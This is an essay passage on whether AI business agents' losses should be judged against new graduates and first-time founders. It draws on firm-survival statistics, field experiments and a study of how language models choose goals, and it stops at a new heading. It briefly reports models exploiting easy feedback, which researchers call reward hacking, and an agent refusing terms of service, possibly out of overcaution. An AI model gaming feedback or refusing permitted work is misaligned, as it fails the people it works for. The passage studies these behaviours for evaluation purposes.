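People who defend agents compare them with new graduates because both have little practice, no track record and no set path. These reasons would have been the same if the agents had made money. It would be fair to suspect the defenders of choosing a low bar if they had made the comparison only after seeing the losses. If an agent started with two years of its own sales records and could use them, it would no longer resemble a beginner, and its defenders would have to compare it with someone more experienced.

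### How the comparison can count against agents

Most graduates eventually find work, so anyone who excuses an agent's bad week by pointing to a graduate's slow start should also judge an agent's bad year against the graduate's later progress.

Few trials have run long enough for this to matter. Bottleneck Labs wrote that it was not impressed enough with the GutCheck agent to let it run beyond 24 hours, but an employer would rarely judge a graduate on one day's work. The Stockholm café, still unprofitable in November, is a better case. After seven months, few owners would blame a manager's losses on inexperience, though they might well blame other factors, such as rent.

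How the improvement happens also matters. A graduate who gets no replies to the first thirty applications can rewrite the next one and remember the lesson. The gains Andon Labs reported at its café and shop came from switching to better models, which is more like replacing the graduate than the graduate learning.

On the other hand, graduates mostly find work with an employer, who supplies the product, the customers and much of the method. They drop the open-ended goal without having achieved it. Most of them end up in jobs, but that is no evidence that they could have turned $1,000 into a profit by themselves. The equivalent question for an agent is whether it can do useful work that somebody else has chosen. The GutCheck agent did its best work on the app's code, which was much closer to a junior employee's job than to a founder's.

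### Stricter standards

Others have held agents to a standard that hardly any graduate would meet. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) proposed testing whether an AI could carry out the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting with $100,000. The AI would research and design products, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A person could still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign documents. He thought something like this could be as little as two years away.

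The instruction is less open than "make money", since it fixes the sales channel, the stake, the target and roughly the deadline. It is also far more demanding, because the money has to grow tenfold. The stake would pay for a lot of trial and error, though, since it is a hundred times what each business received in Make Me a Million-Bench.

Suleyman wrote that he wanted to know what a machine could achieve in the world, not whether it was intelligent as such. He meant a pass to serve as a warning that AI could take over large parts of business activity. A very high bar makes sense for that purpose. An AI that passed would have done something that almost no graduate could do, while one that failed might still be better at business than most people. News reports instead presented the proposal as a measure of what Slashdot's *DeepMind Co-Founder Proposes a New Kind of Turing Test For Chatbots*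 called "human-like intelligence". The Hackaday reply would be a good one if that were the purpose, because a test of human-like intelligence shouldn't fail nearly all humans.

Hackaday also objected that a spreadsheet script choosing mutual funds could do the same, given enough time. At 7% a year, it would need about 34 years. The deadline rules this out, but it is missing from a later version of the test. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) quotes Suleyman as asking whether an agent can "legally" make the million. Adding "legally" is sensible, because without it an agent could pass by billing strangers for work they never ordered, if enough of them paid.

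CEO-Bench implies a different standard, an experienced chief executive. Chen and colleagues write that an agent in their simulated software company faces "the same challenges as a human CEO". They are describing the task, in which the agent starts with $1 million and no customers and sees only what the manager of a real startup could plausibly see, such as sales records, research reports and complaints on social media. Customers' actual satisfaction and the most they would pay stay hidden. Chen and colleagues did not compare their agents with any people, so their results can't show that an agent which runs out of cash has done worse than a chief executive would have, though a reader could easily take the phrase that way.

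The first three steps of the graduate argument don't help the agents much here, because the company already has a product and nobody has to choose a path. The conclusion still applies, though. A poor result shows that the agents fall short of chief executives only if chief executives would have done better with the same controls, which isn't certain. The agent runs the company by writing Python code that calls 34 tools and searches a database of 19 tables, work that a real chief executive would normally leave to the staff. A computer science graduate with no management experience might do better at it than an executive with twenty years' experience who had never written a database query.

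## How do graduates and first-time founders fare?

The case for comparing agents with new graduates rests partly on the premise that most people in a graduate's position achieve little at first. How well the evidence supports this depends on whether they are looking for a job or trying to build a business.

### Graduates looking for work

Among recent college graduates who want a job, most have one. *College graduate unemployment eases, but many still work in jobs* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, reports the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's latest quarterly figures for the United States. In the third quarter of 2026, 5.2% of recent graduates were unemployed, meaning they were looking for work and had none.

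Far more, 42.5%, were underemployed, which the New York Fed defines as working in a job that typically doesn't require a degree. Such jobs aren't necessarily badly paid or unskilled, and some graduates use them to gain experience before moving on.

These figures cover everyone aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree, including people who have had several years to settle. Brand-new graduates probably do worse. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) suggests that unemployment is especially high in the summer, when many new graduates are starting to look for work. Fairlie and Wu also counted people who say they want a job but whom the usual definition of unemployment leaves out, which added nearly two percentage points to the rate.

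It is harder to say how long graduates take to find a first job, because the surveys behind these rates record whether people have work when interviewed, not how long they searched. An unemployment rate of 5% could mean that every graduate is out of work for three of the first sixty months, or that one in twenty never finds work. The summer peak suggests, though only indirectly, that many new graduates need a few months.

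### New firms with employees

New firms last longer than many people think. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) tracked the private-sector establishments (single places of business, such as one shop) that opened in March 2013. The table shows the percentage still operating after each period, for all industries and for three that resemble businesses AI agents have run.

| Years after opening | All industries | Retail | Hotels, restaurants and cafés | Information |
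|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 84.2% | 82.5% | 74.9% |
| 2 | 68.9% | 75.7% | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 50.6% | 58.3% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| 10 | 34.7% | 41.7% | 38.2% | 29.1% |

The 2013 group was fairly typical. *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, gives average survival rates for 1994 to 2022 of 67.7% after two years, 49.2% after five and 33.9% after ten. For businesses that opened in the year to March 2019, Axios (2025) reports a five-year survival rate of 51.6%, ranging from 41.1% in Washington state to 57.6% in West Virginia.

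A business can stay open while losing money, though. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm was still open and losing money after seven months, so statistics like these would count it as a survivor. Some owners also close businesses that haven't failed, because they retire or take a better job.

The figures are also a poor measure of how people starting from nothing fare. BLS measures an establishment's age from the first time it reports having employees, so the figures leave out someone who spends six months trying to sell a product, hires nobody and gives up. They also count a new branch of an old restaurant chain as a new establishment, even though it has a tested menu and a known name.

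### One-person businesses

The SBA Office of Advocacy counts 29.8 million small businesses with no employees, 82.3% of all small businesses in the United States. These "nonemployer" firms are a closer match than firms with employees for an agent that builds a website and tries to sell something from it.

Many businesses without paid employees take in very little. The Census Bureau's *How Much Businesses Without Paid Employees Earn* gives 2019 receipts for such firms owned by women, by members of minorities and by Hispanic people. Between 22% and 29% of each group's firms took in less than $5,000, and about another 45% took in between $5,000 and $24,900. Receipts are sales before costs, so the owners kept less. The chart has no total for all owners, and firms outside these groups may well have taken in more. A low figure needn't mean that a business failed, since some owners only want a little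 extra income from a weekend job.

Businesses with a single owner make modest profits on average. According to the IRS's *SOI Bulletin* (2023), about 28.4 million US tax returns for 2020 reported a nonfarm business that one person owned directly, and these businesses made $337.2 billion in profit, or about $11,900 per return. Profits vary widely, with some owners earning a good living and others losing money.

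The Federal Reserve Banks' *2019 Report on Nonemployer Firms*, based on 5,841 responses to a 2018 survey, found that most nonemployer firms were losing money or only breaking even. Their *2026 Chartbook on Nonemployer Firms* found that these firms were still less likely to be profitable than firms with employees. The chartbook's 5,027 nonemployer respondents are not a random sample, so its results may not hold for all such firms.

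### How long does a first profit take?

To find out how long founders need, researchers have to find them before they have a business and keep track of the ones who give up. Paul Reynolds and Richard Curtin did this in the United States with the Panel Study of Entrepreneurial Dynamics. Starting in 2005, they screened about 32,000 adults, found 1,214 who were starting a business, and interviewed them repeatedly over about six years.

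By the end, roughly three in ten founders had reached a period of steady profit, about half had given up, and most of the rest were still trying. This is probably the best evidence that founders achieve little at first, because it includes people who never sold anything.

Steady profit is a demanding standard, however, and a first sale can come much earlier.

### Five dollars and two hours

One classroom exercise used an instruction similar to the one agents receive. Tina Seelig, who teaches entrepreneurship at Stanford University, describes it in her book *What I Wish I Knew When I Was 20* (2009). She gave each of 14 student teams an envelope containing $5 and asked them to make as much money as possible. They could plan for as long as they liked between Wednesday afternoon and Sunday evening, but once they opened the envelope they had two hours to make the money. On Monday each team had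 three minutes to present its project to the class.

The best teams made more than $600, and the average return was 4,000%, or about $200 per team. One team booked tables at popular restaurants and sold the reservations to people who didn't want to wait. Another checked the pressure of students' bicycle tires for free and charged a dollar to inflate them. Partway through, it began asking for donations instead and earned more. The team that made the most, $650, decided that its most valuable asset was its three minutes in front of the class, and sold that time to a company that wanted to recruit Stanford students.

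These results are evidence against the idea that anybody would struggle with such a goal. On average, the students made a profit, with far less money and much less selling time than any agent in the real-world trials.

But their situation was much easier in other ways. They worked in teams, had days to think and lived among thousands of potential customers. An agent can't pump bicycle tires and doesn't have an audience of Stanford students. The winning idea depended on belonging to a class that recruiters wanted to reach, so a graduate living alone in a small town could not have copied it.

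Seelig's account of the exercise is also a teaching story, not a controlled study. She reports the average and the most memorable successes but no team-by-team results, so it isn't clear how the typical team did or whether any team lost its $5. Fourteen teams averaging $200 would have made about $2,800 in total, and nearly a quarter of that would have come from the team that sold its presentation.

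The teams that made the most money didn't use the $5. They decided it was too little to matter and looked for something else to sell. Most of the agents' losses in Make Me a Million-Bench came from spending the money they had been given. A large stake may have encouraged the agents to spend, though they also had few other ways to reach a customer.

### Fifty thousand dollars and three years

Nigeria's YouWiN! competition gave founders much more money and time. Young Nigerians submitted plans to start a business or expand one they already had. World Bank economist David McKenzie studied the results in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2017).

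Almost 24,000 people applied. The organizers gave the most promising 6,000 a four-day course in writing a business plan, and judges then scored the plans. The highest scorers won outright, and the organizers drew more than 700 other winners by lottery from about 1,800 remaining semi-finalists. Each winner received about $50,000 in stages.

Because a lottery decided who won, winners and losers had similar plans and abilities on average. Later differences between the two groups therefore came from winning.

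McKenzie surveyed both groups for three years. Among people who had planned a new business, lottery winners were 37 percentage points more likely than losers to be running one at the end. Among those who already had a business, winners were 20 points more likely to still have one. In both cases, winners were also over 20 points more likely to have a firm with ten or more workers, which is large for a Nigerian business. They also had higher sales and profits. The money seems to have helped mainly by letting them buy equipment and hire people.

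A gap of 37 points means that at least 37% of the would-be founders who lost the lottery were not running a business three years later, even though they had a serious plan and had beaten most of the other applicants. Many of them could evidently run a business but lacked the money to start one. When they achieved little, it was partly for that reason, so their results are weak evidence of their ability to pursue an open-ended goal.

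That explanation doesn't easily apply to the agents. No business in Make Me a Million-Bench used up its $1,000, so a shortage of cash isn't what stopped them. The agents couldn't have started a business that needs a workshop and ten employees, but they chose businesses that needed neither.

McKenzie's measures of employment and survival also don't show how well winners did by the standard Andon Labs applied to its agents. A winner who spent the whole $50,000 grant on wages and machines would have had a larger firm than one who banked it, but might have ended up with less money.

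Results varied a lot among the applicants and were hard to predict. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success Is Hard* (2019), McKenzie and Dario Sansone found that the judges' scores did not correlate with survival, employment, sales or profits three years later. A few simple facts, such as the founder's age and type of business, predicted slightly more, and machine learning did not noticeably improve on them. If experts can't tell which of these plans will work, a graduate choosing among several ideas probably can't either.

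### Training people to show initiative

An experiment in Togo tested whether people can learn to do better when nobody tells them what to do. Campos, Frese, Goldstein and colleagues (2017, *Teaching personal initiative beats traditional training in boosting small business in West Africa*) recruited 1,500 small-business owners in Lomé, the capital, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 500. One group took a conventional business course in subjects such as accounting and marketing. Another took a course in personal initiative, which taught owners to look for opportunities before others did, set their own goals and plan for obstacles. The third group received no training.

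Each course took 36 hours over four weeks, and a trainer then visited each owner once a month for four months. The researchers surveyed all three groups four times over more than two years. The initiative course raised profits by 30% compared with no training. The conventional course raised them by 11%, which was not statistically significant. Among women, the initiative course raised profits by about 40% and the conventional course by about 5%.

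Small businesses' profits vary so much that the 11% difference could be due to chance, even with 500 owners in each group. A difference that size would be even harder to distinguish from chance with only five businesses per model.

The course improved existing businesses, since the owners had to have been operating for at least a year. Nobody chose a business from scratch, so the trial didn't measure how beginners do in their first weeks. The results do suggest that knowing about accounting and marketing helps less than acting on one's own initiative. A new graduate may have plenty of this knowledge but little initiative, and the same could be true of a language model.

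"A graduate" isn't a fixed standard. If a few weeks of training can raise experienced owners' profits by nearly a third, two equally intelligent graduates could get quite different results because only one had taken such a course.

### Why not set these figures beside an agent's?

Scaling profit by calendar time makes people appear about $300 ahead of Claude. The average US sole owner's profit of $11,900 a year comes to about $104 for every 77 hours, the length of Make Me a Million-Bench. Claude lost an average of $203 per business over that period.

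The comparison is meaningless because the $104 comes mostly from businesses that already had customers, while Claude started with none. A new business typically spends money before it earns any, so its first three days don't represent its average year. Even the shortest official survival rate covers a full year, about 114 times as long as the agents had, and YouWiN! winners had three years.

Founders also choose to start a business, and people with a good idea, some savings or a former employer willing to become a first customer are presumably more likely to try. A graduate picked at random and told to start a business would probably do worse than the founders in the statistics. An agent is in that graduate's position, because it starts a business when a tester tells it to. However, not every founder is unusually well prepared. In the 2018 survey by the Federal Reserve Banks, one in five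 firms without employees existed because the owner lacked other employment options.

Random assignment in YouWiN! solves only part of this problem. It makes the lottery's winners comparable with its losers, but all of them had chosen to apply and had passed a selection that eliminated more than nine in ten applicants, so we can't tell from their results how a typical young Nigerian would have used $50,000.

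Records of human businesses also leave out many failures. According to the Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025), its nonemployer statistics include only businesses with at least $1,000 in receipts for the year, or $1 in construction. None of the fifteen businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench took in $1,000. If people had run them with the same sales and closed them after 77 hours, none would have appeared in these statistics. Comparing the agents with recorded human businesses therefore counts all ten agent businesses that sold nothing but leaves out almost everyone who did equally badly.

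Finally, results depend on the year. Recent-graduate unemployment was 3.6% in March 2019 and 5.6% in March 2026, so an equally capable graduate had a noticeably better chance of finding work in 2019. Many graduates blame AI, but economists are less sure, according to Gaines's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Fairlie and Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers. In *Class of 2026* (2026), the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, instead blames low hiring in nearly all industries and workers holding on to the jobs they have.

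Economic conditions also affect new firms. BLS reports that the lowest one-year survival rate on record in any region was 71.4%, for establishments that opened in the southeastern states in 2008, during a recession. The highest was 84.6%, for those that opened on the Pacific coast in 2021. The same result from a 2026 agent would therefore look better compared with founders from 2008 than with founders from 2021.

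The official figures cover a selected group of people, leave out some failures and span longer periods, so they mostly make people look better than a random graduate would with only three days. Comparing these figures with an agent's losses therefore tends to exaggerate how far the agent has fallen short.

### Do most people achieve little at first?

Good evidence shows that most people who set out to build a business take years to reach a steady profit or never reach one, and that many one-person firms stay very small. The results would look worse if the statistics included people who gave up early.

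The premise looks false when the goal is to earn money by any available means. A graduate who is allowed to take a job will usually find one, though often not one that uses their degree. Seelig's students show that some people can also make money within hours without an employer, at least if they have customers nearby and are free to sell whatever they like. They didn't build lasting businesses, but making as much money as possible in three days doesn't require that.

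The premise is therefore strongest for graduates who have to do roughly what the agents did and start a business online without an audience. No official statistic covers these graduates separately or shows how many would lose money in their first three days. A figure like nine in ten is plausible, but it is a guess. It is also quite possible that most graduates would lose money but less than Claude did, or make a few more sales for the same money.

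## Why might the comparison with a graduate mislead?

If somebody gave each of a hundred graduates $1,000, a laptop and 77 hours, and counted how many lost money, that would fill the gap in the statistics, but comparing the graduates with an agent could still mislead. There are five objections to the comparison, some much stronger than others.

### Graduates choose their own goals

A graduate who becomes a nursery teacher and one who joins a bank can both be doing well, because they wanted different things. Official statistics don't account for this, so a musician with a degree who works in a bar to keep her days free counts as underemployed, even though she may have the life she chose. An agent's goal, by contrast, comes from someone else. Bottleneck Labs told its seven agents "Make as much money as you can, starting now", regardless of what the agents might have preferred.

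People's values affect the goals they set. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) asked 176 people to imagine a room full of ordinary objects and invent at least three ways of passing the time there. People who valued new experiences over tradition and security came up with activities that independent raters found more novel and more fun. If a graduate's career reflects her values, we can't rank it above or below an agent's bank balance, because the two have no common unit.

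A tester can give a graduate the same instruction as the agent, much as Tina Seelig did with her students, and count the dollars each makes, rather than compare the agent with a whole career. People often pursue goals that others set for them, such as sales quotas.

Comparing results in dollars is only a partial solution, because it leaves out the value of the graduate's time. At $15 an hour, 77 hours of work are worth $1,155. A graduate who made a $50 profit in that time would have beaten all fifteen businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench, but she might still feel she had wasted the week.

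A profit figure also can't distinguish an agent that declines a task on principle from one that doesn't bother to do it. For example, according to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, which may have been admirable or overcautious.

The graduate also has to care about the goal. If she can't keep the profit, she has little reason to try hard. If she keeps the profit but doesn't pay for the losses, she has a reason to gamble.

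So the objection is right that we shouldn't compare an agent's losses with how graduates' lives and careers are going. But it is mostly wrong about money, since we can still compare those losses with what graduates earn when someone asks them to earn as much as they can.

### People and models choose goals differently

A graduate and an agent may decide what to work on in very different ways, even if the graduate argument is right that neither knows at first. The best evidence comes from *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), which used a game where players choose what to learn.

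The player is an apprentice alchemist. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions and then chooses ingredients for it in order. Some potions need two ingredients and some need four. Each has a single correct recipe, and the flask fills if the player gets it right and stays empty otherwise. Some recipes have parts in common, so solving one potion can help with another. The game has three stages:

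1. For 12 practice turns, the game assigns the potion.
2. For 144 turns, the player chooses freely.
3. In a surprise test of 32 turns, the player has to brew each of the six potions four times, along with two new potions whose recipes can be worked out from the others.

Nobody warned the players about the test or paid them extra for learning recipes. Anyone who learned more than one did so by choice.

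The human players were 175 university students, who are similar to new graduates. Five models each played a text version of the game 50 times and could see all their earlier turns. Four were general models from 2025. The developers of the fifth, Centaur, trained it on psychology experiments so that it would behave like a person. The table shows the averages.

| Measure | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
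|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with freely chosen potions | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Success in the test, six familiar potions | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Success in the test, two new potions | 15% | 9% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Turns spent on two-ingredient potions | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Turns repeating the previous potion | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
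| Spread of choices (entropy) | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

Entropy measures how evenly a player divided the free turns among the potions. If *p*ᵢ is the share of turns spent on potion *i*, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ. It is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and ln 6, or about 1.79, for one who picks all six equally often. The students' entropy of 1.67 matches an even split among about 5.3 potions, and GPT-5's 0.12 matches an even split among about 1.1.

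The students typically worked through the potions, learned several recipes and then practiced them in rotation. GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and repeated it, so it succeeded on 87% of its free turns but only 22% of the test. A player who knows one of the six recipes scores about 17% on the test, which was GPT-5's median score.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse. Its favorite potion was the first on the list in all 50 runs, and it usually kept choosing that potion even though the model succeeded no more often than someone guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose potions much as the students did and learned the recipes better, but its scores varied far less between runs than the students' scores did between individuals.

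Molinaro and colleagues tried several ways of closing the gap. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its success on free turns to 99%, but it still repeated the previous potion 98% of the time. Telling models to act like the human participants changed little. Replacing the potions with acrobatic moves or made-up words did not change the overall pattern, although Claude improved a lot with the acrobatics. The researchers also had a newer model, GPT-5.4, play on a copy of the website the students had used. It succeeded on only 27% of its free turns and repeated itself on 84% of all choices.

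Molinaro and colleagues call repeating a known recipe "reward hacking", meaning that a model exploits an easy source of positive feedback. That seems harsh, because nobody had asked the models to learn all six recipes, and a business owner who finds one product that sells would be sensible to keep selling it. Claude tended to repeat a recipe that had failed, which is harder to defend.

A second game in the same study is closer to business, because it has a score. Players fill as many fishing nets as they can, each with one kind of animal. They can switch to another kind partway through a net, but they lose what they have collected for it. The amounts available keep changing, so switching is often the better choice. Players have to decide when to abandon a project, as the owner of a struggling shop does.

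People in this game wait too long to switch. The researchers calculated how much a player stands to gain by switching when equally likely to switch or stay. The figure is 0 for a perfect player, and it averaged 3.17 for people, 2.49 for Gemini and 4.55 for GPT-5. Gemini filled an average of 39.0 nets, people 38.6 and GPT-5 36.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each of those.

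When the game supplied a score, two of the models did about as well as people, or nearly as well. This suggests that "make money" may produce more similar choices than a goal that leaves players to decide what counts as doing well. However, the human data for the fishing game were public, and Gemini may have been trained on them.

Earlier evidence suggests a different gap, in the kinds of activity that people and models propose. Lu and colleagues gave their imaginary-room task to both people and GPT-4o. When the room contained another person, 58% of people's ideas involved more than one player, compared with 29% of GPT-4o's. Household activities and relaxation made up 32% of people's ideas but only 3% of the model's. Giving GPT-4o the values and thinking style of each human participant didn't close the gap. 74% of its ideas were then mental or artistic, and when the room contained another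 person, only 24% were social.

Raters nevertheless found GPT-4o's ideas more novel and more fun than people's. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because raters saw all of the people's ideas but only the model's first idea for each profile. It also tested only one model, which is now old, and nobody had to carry out the activities. A business idea can likewise seem novel but attract no customers.

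A graduate and an agent may both struggle with an open-ended goal for different reasons, so the graduate's difficulties don't necessarily explain the agent's. A graduate might fail after trying six products for half a day each, while an agent might fail after spending three days on the first product it thought of. Advice to be more patient might help the graduate but would make the agent do worse.

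Even if agents and graduates think differently, their results can be compared, just as an employer can compare the sales of two job applicants who think very differently. If agents lose money because they settle on a project too early, comparing them with graduates is one way to find that out.

The lack of variety among copies of a model changes how to read a comparison with graduates. Suppose every graduate and every copy of an agent has a 10% chance of making a profit. If ten graduates succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one makes a profit is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If ten copies all choose the same business and do the same things, the chance could be as low as 10%. On average, the same number would make a profit in each group, but an investor who can afford to back ten projects should prefer the graduates.

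Agents in business trials may not be that uniform. Claude Fable 5.2's five businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench included funeral programs and energy-code reports, which doesn't look like a fixation on the first option. Molinaro and colleagues warn that their findings still need confirmation in applied settings. Their main tests used models from 2025, with GPT-5 set to do minimal reasoning, so the results are a weak guide to what agents in late 2026 would choose.

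### Graduates keep learning

A graduate who has a bad week selling T-shirts learns from it. An agent may not, because a new run can start with the same model, the same instruction and an empty memory. If so, one bad week may be a fair sample of how the agent will do in later weeks, whereas the graduate is still learning.

One reply is that the harness can save notes, so an agent that writes down which supplier overcharged it can read the note in its next session. Molinaro and colleagues' experiment gives some indication of how much a record matters. They reran the potion game but let the models see only the last 12, 24, 48 or 120 turns. Most models did worse when they could see less, but their choice of potions hardly changed. A longer memory may therefore help an agent carry out a project without making it better at picking one.

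Notes also don't guarantee learning, since an agent can write down the wrong lesson, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did about its misclicks in the AI Village. People draw wrong lessons too, but a graduate usually has a friend or boss who can point out the mistake.

The other reply is that developers replace models so quickly that an agent improves without learning anything itself. On Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Astra's average balance is 61% higher than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model from the same company. Real businesses have benefited too. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune in June 2026 that the vending machine at Anthropic's office was doing so well after six months that it had become slightly boring. After a year, he said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better."

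That is an opinion from someone whose company builds such systems, and nobody had given a person the same machine to run. It also isn't clear how much of the improvement came from new models. As IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out, the second phase of the project introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles together, so nobody can say what each contributed. (The same is true of many graduates. Someone who does better in her second year may have learned a lot, or may have acquired a better manager and a larger budget.)

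Model replacement and learning on the job also improve different things. A new model may be better at negotiating or writing code in general, but it won't come with local facts, such as that a particular café's customers never buy sandwiches after three o'clock. A graduate learns such facts on the job, but an agent has to keep them in notes that the next model can use. However, an agent's owner can copy useful notes to a hundred other agents, which is impossible with a graduate's experience.

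This objection is a good reason to compare equal stretches of time. It is fair to compare a fresh agent's first three days with a graduate's first three days on the same goal. But the results are very little help in predicting how the two would compare after a year, when the graduate will have learned from her customers and the agent may be running on a different model. Finding that out requires running both for a year. The agent should then keep its notes and upgrades if an owner would really use it that way, but the result would measure the performance of a business that keeps buying new models rather than the ability of any single model.

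### The same score can have different causes

Gemini 2.5 Pro's misclicks kept it from listing a product for most of two weeks, and it sold nothing. A graduate could list her product on the first morning and also sell nothing, because nobody wants it. A table of results would show the same result for both.

A simple formula shows what the table would hide. Let *L* be 1 if the product is on sale and 0 if it isn't, *V* the number of people who would visit the page, and *c* the share of visitors who would buy. Then:

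sales = *L* × *V* × *c*

An agent and a graduate can both make no sales for different reasons. Suppose each of their pages would get 650 visitors once online, and 1.7% of visitors would buy the agent's product but none would buy the graduate's. The agent makes no sales because it fails to click the button that puts its page online. If somebody clicks it for the agent, it makes about 11 sales. The same help wouldn't get the graduate any sales, because her page is already online and her problem is the product.

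Firestone (2020) makes this point more generally in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* by distinguishing competence (ability) from performance (results on the day). A system can fail a test because it lacks the competence or because something superficial gets in the way. For example, babies seem to know that things fall, because they stare longer, as if surprised, when researchers show them an object floating in mid-air. They drop their toys as though they didn't know this, but the reason seems to be poor control of their hands.

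The distinction can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak English, but that could be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a human language.

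Firestone draws three rules from cases like these. He developed them mainly for image recognition, but they carry over to business:

- Give the machine human limits. Altered photographs that fool computer vision often look normal to people. When researchers made the alterations work on machines that saw through a model of the human eye, the pictures began to fool people too. In a business trial, one might cap an agent's emails at the number a person could write.
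- Give people the machine's limits. Some image-recognition programs label patterns of visual noise as "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", which looks absurd until one learns that they have to pick from a fixed list. People who had to pick from such a list tended to agree with the programs. A graduate might likewise work without a phone or friends.
- Change the task where identical tasks would be unfair. Researchers who study learning reward rats with water and children with stickers, since offering dollars to a rat would test something else. A graduate could list products through a website while an agent does so by sending commands directly to the shop's software.

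Language models have wrongly appeared worse than people before because the two were tested under different conditions. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people beat models at tracking grammar in complicated sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

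Millière and Rathkopf call an obstacle of this kind an auxiliary factor, meaning that it lowers the result but isn't part of the ability being tested. Whether a misclick is auxiliary therefore depends on what the test is meant to measure. In a test of business sense it is auxiliary, and somebody should fix the button. But clicking is part of running an online shop without help, so if the test measures that ability, an agent that never gets the shop open because of a misclick has failed.

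Inaction, such as the long sleeps of Bottleneck Labs' agents, is a harder case. Deciding to act is a large part of what an open-ended goal tests, and an owner gains nothing from an ability that an agent doesn't use. A graduate who did nothing for two of her three days would not get much credit for her potential either. A defender could say that the agents were capable of more and that a better prompt would have woken them up. That might be a fair excuse for a specified task, but it is less convincing when the goal is open-ended.

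Performance can also mislead when the agent does well. *Performance and Competence*, a blog post about the roboticist Rodney Brooks, summarizes his argument that people generalize too readily from a machine's success. If a person does one sophisticated task well, we can reasonably assume they can do many others, but we can't assume this of a machine. A graduate who had made eleven sales could almost certainly also explain to a customer why a parcel was late, but someone would have to check whether an agent could.

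Even equal averages can hide this kind of difference. In the potion game, students chose two-ingredient potions on 61% of their free turns and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 62%, but the match was almost accidental. The students mixed easy and hard potions, while Claude mostly stuck with whichever potion came first on the list. As a result, it chose a two-ingredient potion nearly every time in most runs and hardly ever in most of the others.

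An agent doesn't have to work the way people do. Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a method merely because it isn't human, and say that what matters is whether it carries over to new cases. An agent that made a profit by testing 500 advertisements an hour would have a real ability, though no graduate could work like that, whereas one that had memorized the best prices for one simulator would not.

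This is the most serious of the five objections, because it applies to every comparison based on a final balance. The comparison is still worth making, but it needs better evidence. In Bottleneck Labs' records, for example, the seven agents used their tools 27,053 times, but their paid advertisements were shown only 76 times, so the problem was clearly with *V*. If a tester supplied several hundred visitors and the agents still sold nothing, there would be a much stronger case that they couldn't choose a good product, as there was for Nim and grammar.

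### A low bar can excuse anything

If we discount an agent's failure whenever people would fail too, its defenders can always look for people who would fail. Matching graduates also shows little about an agent's ability when the task is nearly impossible. Almost nobody could turn $1,000 into $1 million in three days, so an agent that tried and failed would match nearly every graduate, as would a program that did nothing.

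Weak human comparisons are common elsewhere in AI. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, gives the example of a study that compared doctors' answers to 195 medical questions on Reddit with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, but only 22% of the doctors'. Collins thinks such results often show how mediocre the human answers were more than how competent the AI was. Doctors answering strangers on Reddit were presumably not doing their most careful work.

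Weak competitors made ChatGPT look good in that study, and a weak competitor makes an agent's failure look normal in the graduate argument. The graduate is also imaginary, whereas the Reddit doctors wrote real answers that anyone could read. Nobody has watched a group of graduates try to build a business in 77 hours, so a defender of the agent can assume they would do as badly as it did, whatever its result.

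People can also exaggerate what humans can do. A critic who pictures a confident founder with a network of contacts is inventing a graduate just as much as the defender is. Both could avoid this by committing, before the trial, to a figure for how graduates would do. If a defender predicts that nine in ten graduates would lose money and a later test finds that only four in ten do, the defender can no longer excuse an agent's losses by saying that most graduates would have lost money too.

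The software researcher Monperrus argues that for most digital tasks, matching human performance is now the least we should expect of AI. By that standard, doing no worse than a graduate would be a weak excuse for an agent. But a business has to persuade strangers to spend their money, which most digital tasks don't require, so matching people may still be an achievement here. We won't know how high a standard that is until someone measures how well people do.

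The objection therefore holds against careless uses of the graduate argument, but not against the careful version, which only compares agents with matched people. Even then, doing better than a matched person doesn't show that an agent is good at the job. Claude's funeral business lost $503, which would still be a loss to its owner even if a graduate would have lost $600.

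## What happened when people and agents ran the same simulated business?

Researchers can easily give people and agents the same business, customers and starting money in a simulation, unlike in the real-money trials. A few have compared them this way, and the winner varies. Two early models beat a person at running a vending machine. Three novices easily beat every model in the MerchantBench online shop. At a battery company, some models beat the average business student, but later models fell behind.

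### One person and a vending machine

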